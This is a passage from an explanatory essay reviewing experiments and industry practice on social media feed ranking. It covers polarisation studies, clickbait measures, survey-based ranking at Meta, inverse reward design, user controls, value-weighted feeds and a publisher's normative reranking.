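On average across the five rankers, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. A combined index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Individually, only Add News (0.044) and the ranker that also lowered toxic posts (0.042) had significant effects on the index. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

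The polarisation result is significant at the usual 5% level, but it was one of ten primary outcomes. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 40%. In its favour, the estimates for all five rankers are in the same direction, and the change is similar in size to the one in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. The two teams share members, though, so the second study isn't a fully independent replication.

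Neither the Meta studies nor Gauthier and colleagues found any effect on affective polarisation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of the extension experiments. A chronological feed can be full of partisan hostility if the user follows hostile people, whereas the extensions targeted hostile posts directly or added material meant to counter them. The extensions' effects were also small enough to go undetected in other experiments.

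Extensions still depend on the posts that a platform sends. Bluesky, a social network with an open design, lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues used this to control the whole ranking in a study published in *Nature* and described in Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans each used a chronological feed, an engagement-ranked feed modelled on those of major platforms, or a "diversified extremity" feed that reduced the influence of extreme users and of accounts that post unusually often.

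Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Users came to see their network as more hostile towards the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, which the researchers hadn't expected.

The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and its users judged other people's views of toxic posts more accurately. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, the feed only reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify and did not select content. But according to Northwestern, it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. If toxicity was part of the ranking, the fall in toxicity mostly shows that the feed worked as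 intended, and the effects on users are more informative.

### Whether better feeds lose users

People may use a feed less when toxic posts are hidden because they miss something they valued, or because the feed no longer keeps them there against their wishes. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Mateusz Stalinski and two colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in an experiment. They recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in the summer of 2022. One of the researchers explains in ProMarket that an extension hid posts and comments that at least two in ten people would probably find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Over six weeks, people in the treatment group spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook. Some of them spent more time on other platforms, such as Reddit, instead.

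The researchers then showed posts of varying toxicity to 4,120 people in a survey experiment. Greater toxicity made people 18% more likely to open a post's comments. To measure welfare, they asked how much money people would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts, since someone who finds the posts unpleasant should ask for more. By this measure, some toxic posts attracted clicks but left people worse off, so a click on a toxic post is poor evidence that the user values it. The overall results were mixed, however, so a click doesn't prove that the post harmed the user.

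The other experiments also measured both use and what people reported:

| Experiment | Comparison | Use | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | No significant change in well-being |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | No significant change | Less anger and sadness while scrolling |
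| Stray and colleagues | Five rankers against platform defaults | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.20, X up 0.32 | Slightly worse experiences (−0.038 standard deviations) |
| Northwestern University | Diversified against engagement feed on Bluesky | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | More enjoyment after the election |

The evidence that changing the feed reduces time spent on a platform is most consistent for Facebook. Time fell there both when an extension hid toxic posts and when the five rankers changed the feed, though the second drop was only 22 seconds a day. Piccardi and colleagues may have found no loss on X because hostile political posts there drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, so ranking them lower did not make the feed less engaging.

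The extra time on X is harder to explain, because reordering posts shouldn't have increased it if X's ranking already maximised the time people spend there. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has reached the point where it can benefit society only by losing business. The increase also suggests that X wasn't optimising only for desktop time, or that it did so inefficiently. But the extension changed three platforms' feeds at once, so some of the increase could be time that people would otherwise have spent on Facebook or Reddit.

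Users reported worse experiences mainly with Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Stray and colleagues suggest that people find bad news and posts that contradict their preconceptions unpleasant, and that these rankers may have displaced posts from accounts users had chosen to follow. Add News also reduced polarisation the most, which suggests that what may be good for society can conflict with what users like. The conflict isn't inevitable, because the ranker that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarisation nearly as much without a significant fall in reported experience.

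### What the designs leave out

A chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but it isn't what users would choose. An account that posts thirty times a day gets thirty places in it, even if the posts are dull. The feed also reflects the algorithm's earlier influence, because people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that it can build up within seven weeks. The Twitter audit may therefore understate how much the ranking had shaped what people saw.

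The extension experiments mostly avoid this by comparing a new ranking with the platform's current one, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to replace it. But if the new ranking makes no difference, the current one might still be doing harm that the new one doesn't fix. On Bluesky, the researchers could compare all three kinds of feed, but they had to imitate commercial ranking without the commercial platforms' data or models.

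Exposure lasted a moment in the Twitter audit, a week in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, and six months in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Effects in platforms' own tests have sometimes reversed after a few months, so short studies may catch only a first reaction. Stray and colleagues argue that their results should last because users usually adjust to a ranking change within about three months. However, their later evidence comes from fewer people, since nearly 17,000 responded to the first survey and only 3,739 to the last, although the losses were similar in every group.

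The extensions work only on computers, but most people use social media on phones. If a participant does a quarter of her scrolling on a computer, and effects are proportional to exposure, changing her whole feed would have four times the effect, or 6 degrees instead of 1.5. Nobody has tested whether effects are proportional to exposure. A few posts might be enough to produce the full effect, in which case changing the feed on phones too would add little.

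People who agree to install software that records their feeds aren't typical users either. In the Twitter audit, 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in the survey. Bluesky's users also lean left. Participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had to select the feed themselves, so their expectations could have affected their answers. By contrast, 74% of participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment noticed no effect on their use of X.

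Each experiment treats a small share of users, scattered among people whose feeds don't change, so it misses effects that would appear if a platform made the change for everyone. When the extension hid toxic posts from people, their own new posts became less toxic. If a platform hid such posts from everyone, each user would see fewer of them both because of the filter and because her friends wrote fewer. Creators might also stop producing material that no longer spread. These effects could be larger than the ones the experiments measure. They could also be unwelcome, for instance if creators learned to write insults that the classifier can't recognise.

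Findings can also change with events and with the platform. On Bluesky, engagement ranking amplified outrage and political content about twice as much after the election as before it, even though the researchers controlled the ranking. X has changed its ranking since the audit, from predicting ten actions in April 2023 to predicting fifteen by May 2026. Researchers would need to survey people again to learn whether they want the political posts that X now chooses for them.

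## Changing what the ranking optimises

A browser extension can only rearrange the posts that a platform sends it, while the company that runs the platform can change the score itself. Stray and colleagues examined cases in which companies had done this for the sake of values such as accuracy, diversity and well-being, and found a common pattern:

1. Staff notice a bad outcome and identify the kind of content behind it.
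2. They operationalise the idea, which means building a procedure that recognises such content. This is usually a model trained on examples that people have labelled.
3. They adjust the recommender to show more or less of it.

Engineers can make the adjustment in training, by adding the new measure to the model's objectives. They can also make it at launch, by favouring product changes that improve the measure, or in serving, by removing individual items or moving them up or down.

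### Clickbait

Ranking by clicks rewarded attention-grabbing titles, so once staff had identified the problem, they looked for measures that were harder to game. Yahoo and Facebook began to use dwell time, which is how long someone spends on a page before returning to the list of recommendations. Facebook also compared a post's clicks with its shares. Suppose a brake guide and a post titled "You won't believe what this cyclist found in her tyre" each get a thousand clicks. If people spend a minute and a half on the guide and share it forty times, but leave the other post after six seconds and share it twice, the second post is probably clickbait.

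Such rules miss a lot of clickbait, such as a slideshow that holds people for a minute and a half by spreading one fact over twenty pages. Companies including Flipboard and Facebook later trained classifiers on material people had labelled as clickbait. Stray and colleagues report that these worked better than hand-made measures alone, and attribute this to the larger amount of human feedback and the more flexible model. With a classifier, engineers can train the ranker to avoid clickbait, hold back a feature that increases it, or rank the posts it flags lower.

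Showing less clickbait tends to reduce clicks at first. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's own report that when it added watch time to clicks as a target in 2012, clicks fell but long-term retention rose. The tests of YouTube's tabloid-style videos and Facebook's quality terms also gave early results that later reversed. In the Facebook test, removing the terms against clickbait and ad farms (sites that exist mainly to carry advertising) had the largest effect, so those terms were probably useful.

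Usage doesn't always recover with time after a ranking change. When Facebook gave a test group a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiments, people with a chronological feed spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and by 2022 they were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

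Stray and colleagues mainly criticise the three-step practice for being reactive. Companies fix one problem at a time, often after it has spread, and each round of research, labelling and training takes months if not years. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, ranking by time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

The first step also depends on what staff happen to notice. Stray and colleagues argue that this favours problems that affect designers and their social circles, and builds in the designers' moral views. For example, an engineer will spot clickbait in her own feed but miss a problem confined to a language she can't read.

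A machine in an assistance game would stay uncertain about what the user wants, ask her when the answer is worth the interruption, and accept correction. The three-step practice also allows for correction, but staff make the corrections slowly. Until they do, the recommender optimises its current formula as if it were complete.

### Predicting survey answers

Platforms can add users' own judgments to the ranking formula by asking a small random sample of them about items they have seen. A model trained on their answers then estimates how any user would answer about any candidate item. Technically, this is the same kind of task as predicting a click. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up were already using such surveys. YouTube, for example, asks viewers what they thought of a video and has trained a model to predict "potential survey responses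 for everyone".

The wording of survey questions matters a great deal. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which may be why one YouTube survey offered a single negative option, "not good", and four positive ones up to "absolutely outstanding". Predictions of survey answers are also rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, which means the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation.

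Weak predictions can still be useful when a platform applies them to billions of choices. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by whether it predicted users would call it "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Two publications from Meta have since provided some evidence.

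Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a short video matches their interests. A small model estimates the probability of a favourable answer from the main ranker's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, and further information about the user and the video. This estimate became one term in the final ranking formula and also helps choose candidate videos.

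Users agreed with 48.3% of the video matches picked by Meta's earlier rule for guessing people's interests, and with 63.2% of those picked by the new model. The new model found 66.1% of the real matches, up from 45.4%. In an A/B test with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention, but gives no figure for it and doesn't state how long the test ran.

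Users and the company both seem to have gained here, but the evidence on users is partly circular because the ratings that improved came from the kind of survey the model had learned to predict. If people answer that a video matches their interests but later regret spending the evening watching, neither the model nor the test will detect that regret.

How a company chooses its question is more troubling. In 2026, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions that Meta had put to users in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They added the answers to a model that predicted whether someone would come back the next day:

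| Question | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a significant difference, so the researchers built their ranking model on it. But the cyclist can truthfully answer that she is very likely to come back for more bike-lane quarrels while wishing she wouldn't. A company that selects survey questions by how well they predict return visits gets a better forecast of retention, based on users' own answers. The model left out whether her time was well spent because that answer didn't improve the forecast.

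The ranking raises a video only if the estimated probability of a favourable answer is above 0.76, and lowers it only if the probability is below 0.38. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large (0.026 percentage points), and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that such a short test doesn't establish any longer-run value to users. Meta's Reels test also suggests that they may have used the wrong standard for judging survey questions, because ranking by interest match reportedly improved retention even though the interest-match question barely helped to predict who would return.

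These systems survey users, which is a real advance on relying on clicks. But they survey at random, rather than when a particular answer would change what the user sees. Random sampling is useful because it gives the model training data that isn't limited to the keenest users. A platform could keep the random survey and add a few questions for users whose preferences it can't work out. In the essay example, one such question raised the value of every later post by 0.7.

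Platforms also need to check the predictions constantly. The top-ranked items out of 500 candidates will include many that the model overrates, because overrating an item moves it up the ranking. Stray and colleagues (2022) describe predicted answers as proxies that platforms must keep comparing with real ones.

### Treating the metric as a clue

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2017, changes how a system interprets the metric it receives. An ordinary recommender told to maximise watch time takes watch time to be the goal. Under inverse reward design, the system asks why a designer with some other goal in mind might have chosen watch time, given the conditions in which she tested it. By Bayes' rule,

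P(goal | metric) ∝ P(metric | goal, test conditions) · P(goal)

A metric counts as evidence for a goal if maximising it served that goal well in the test conditions. It gives no information about conditions the designer never considered.

Suppose a designer chose watch time as the metric when viewers had to start every video themselves, and the platform later added autoplay. She may have wanted people to watch as much as possible, or to watch only what they had chosen. Watch time was an equally good metric for both goals before autoplay, so the system can't determine from it which goal she had. In this invented example, a minute of chosen viewing is worth 1 under either goal, but an unchosen minute is worth 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

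| | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes the user chose | 30 | 25 |
| Minutes that autoplay added | 0 | 35 |
| Value if all viewing counts | 30 | 60 |
| Value if unchosen viewing counts against | 30 | −10 |
| Average, if both goals are equally likely | 30 | 25 |

A recommender that optimises the metric literally turns autoplay on and gets 60 minutes per session. One that uses inverse reward design leaves autoplay off, but has a reason to ask which goal is right. With a reliable answer, it would get 60 minutes half the time and 30 the other half. That averages 45 minutes per session, 15 more than it gets by always leaving autoplay off.

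This method is closer to an assistance game than any other here because it includes uncertainty about the goal in its calculation. Stray and colleagues suggested in 2021 that recommender designers could use it to find combinations of metrics that capture what they intended. They didn't test this, so there are no figures for its effect on engagement.

The method can fail in two obvious ways. First, the system can only be uncertain about possibilities that someone has described to it. If its data don't distinguish the minutes users chose to watch from those they didn't, it will turn autoplay on with complete confidence. Second, the method assumes that the company chose the metric as an honest attempt to express the goal. If the company chose watch time because it sells advertising, even careful inference from the metric will recover the company's goal rather than the user's.

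### Controls

Users can correct a feed most directly through its controls, such as "not interested", muting a topic or switching to a chronological feed. Most platforms at the workshop said that fewer than 10% of their users used any control other than following accounts, though one had increased use as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find or prompting people to use it.

Defaults have an even larger effect. A 2021 Meta document, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, reported that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure shows how many people want to see like counts, because many users keep whichever setting is the default. A company would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 0.72% that nobody minds the counts.

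Stray and colleagues say that users neglect these controls for several reasons, including not knowing they exist, finding them hard to use and seeing no benefit in them. It is often unclear how much a setting will change, or for how long. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that "Show Less" temporarily lowers a reel's ranking score. That suits someone who is tired of a subject this evening but would frustrate someone who wants it gone for good. An assistant that was unsure which the user meant could ask. One proposed remedy for confusion about settings is to show people which posts a setting would add and remove before they commit to it.

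Negative feedback can improve a feed even when it is rare. Facebook found in 2022 that people gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it trained a model on light negative feedback, such as clicking the X to close a post, and used the predictions in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Some people use reports and blocks strategically to bury posts, so platforms cap these signals or give users trust scores. Those safeguards aren't needed when a complaint affects only the user's own feed, so a platform could act on it there immediately and be slower to apply it to other people's feeds.

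Asking people whether a control works is a poor way to audit it. Stray and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which users were more satisfied with a system that gave them controls, even though the controls had random effects. In a 2021 study, people could change how diverse their news was, but their perception of its diversity did not correlate with its actual diversity.

An audit therefore has to measure the feed and compare it with what the feed would have shown anyway. Suppose volunteers press "not interested" on every political post for two weeks, but for half of them a browser extension stops the presses from reaching the platform. Political posts fall from 30% to 22% of the feed in the group whose presses get through, and from 30% to 26% in the blocked group, perhaps because an election has just ended. The button then accounts for 4 of the 8 percentage points in the first group's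 drop.

A control that passed such a test would meet the requirement to accept correction, but the user would still have to notice the problem, find the button and guess what it does. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that research on recommenders still treats control as a secondary concern, and that the systems "push" where they should "negotiate".

### Feeds ranked by chosen values

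Buttons act on one post or topic at a time, so users can't use them to ask for a kinder feed or one with less boasting. Participants in the 2024 workshop speculated that a language model could let users describe such wishes in their own words. They also recognised that people who won't tap a button may not write a sentence either.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, give users a fixed vocabulary instead. They use 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. The procedure has three parts:

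1. The language model GPT-4o reads each post, with its images and links, and scores how strongly it expresses each value, from 0 to 6.
2. The user sets a weight between −1 and 1 for each value.
3. The system multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total.

If the cyclist gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 on caring and 2 on power gets 3 points. The model labels posts about as well as people do. On more than 4,500 posts, its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from the other raters' average by 1.07.

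In the first experiment, 141 people each saw pairs of feeds made from their own X posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They always recognised a feed ranked by concern for nature, but did no better than chance when the value was not upsetting other people. A second experiment, with 250 people, let users set sliders for all the values. They recognised their feeds less reliably as they adjusted more sliders, although the decline levelled off.

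Part of the reason may be that the weighted scores are added together. With weights of 1 for caring and −1 for power, a post that scores 6 on both gets a total of zero, the same as a weather report. A post that attacks a value also scores 0 on it, so the cyclist can use the caring slider to raise kind posts but not to separate cruel posts from neutral ones.

The order of posts in the feeds that users built was almost unrelated to X's order. The average rank correlation was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is partly because the score ignores the user's interests, which influenced the feeds only through X's earlier selection of posts. A heart-warming post about a stranger's aquarium could therefore rank above the brake guide.

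Recognising a feed is also a much weaker result than preferring it. The recognition tests don't show whether people would return to such a feed, or what the platform would lose by offering it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite early evidence that pushing down posts with anti-democratic attitudes did not measurably reduce engagement, but that intervention targeted one kind of post, while their own reorders everything.

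*Alexandria* (2025) takes a similar approach with a larger library of values, and reranks feeds as people browse. A supplementary test used language models as judges. The models were told which values had determined the ranking, and they identified the reranked feed 71.3% of the time. This confirms that the reranking has a visible effect, but it is poor evidence that a person would recognise it.

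Of the methods researchers have tried on real feeds, sliders go furthest in letting users say what they want and change their minds. But the system takes the settings as correct. If a user turns up "tradition" hoping for folk music and gets sermons, the system has no way to detect the misunderstanding or ask about it. It could learn a good deal by treating the settings as a first guess and asking the user about a few posts.

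### A publisher's norms

Other methods impose values that somebody else has chosen. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, a method known as NAILS, let a news publisher decide what mix of categories its recommender should favour. If each article belongs to one category, the new score is

new score = predicted probability of a click × (target share of the category / current share)

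Suppose the recommender currently gives entertainment 40% of its predicted clicks and news 10%, and the editor wants 30% and 20%. Entertainment articles then get a multiplier of 0.75 and news articles a multiplier of 2.

| | Celebrity story: before | Celebrity story: after | Council report: before | Council report: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 12% | 9% | 5% | 10% |
| Second reader | 12% | 9% | 3% | 6% |

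The council report now comes first for one reader but not for the other, so individual tastes still count. (The full method then rescales each reader's figures to add up to 100%.) The publisher doesn't have to retrain anything, and a single setting controls how strongly the target applies.

Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS on logs from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, which cover more than a million readers. One target copied the mix of articles that editors had made available, and the other gave every category an equal share. Using the editors' mix slightly improved the recommender's accuracy in predicting clicks, while using equal shares generally reduced it. NAILS brought individual readers' top ten articles only a little closer to the editors' mix. An older method, CaliRec, which builds each list to fit the target, came much closer. NAILS did better on the total across all readers,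 where extra sport articles for one reader can offset extra politics articles for another. The researchers ran no live test, so the effect on visits is unknown.

The values here are the publisher's, as Kruse and colleagues acknowledge, and two of them work for the newspaper's parent company. The first target may not even represent editorial judgment. A newspaper may publish a lot of crime stories because readers click on them, and matching its output would then indirectly optimise for engagement.

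Only editors can correct the target in NAILS, which they can do quickly by changing a number. The system treats the target as certain and collects no feedback on it from readers. This may be acceptable for a newspaper, since people choose one partly for its editors' judgment and can switch to another. It would be harder to defend on a social network that someone joined to hear from friends.

The people affected by a ranking could help set its target instead. Stray and colleagues describe a food-donation service that built its matching system with its donors, volunteer drivers, recipients and staff. The designers modelled each participant's preferences and used the models to rank the options for every delivery. The system counted each ranking as a vote, with more points for higher places. The designers reported that food went where it was more needed and that participants thought the system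 fairer. A newspaper could hold the same kind of vote on its mix of categories, but its readers would have to be willing to answer questions about their preferences.
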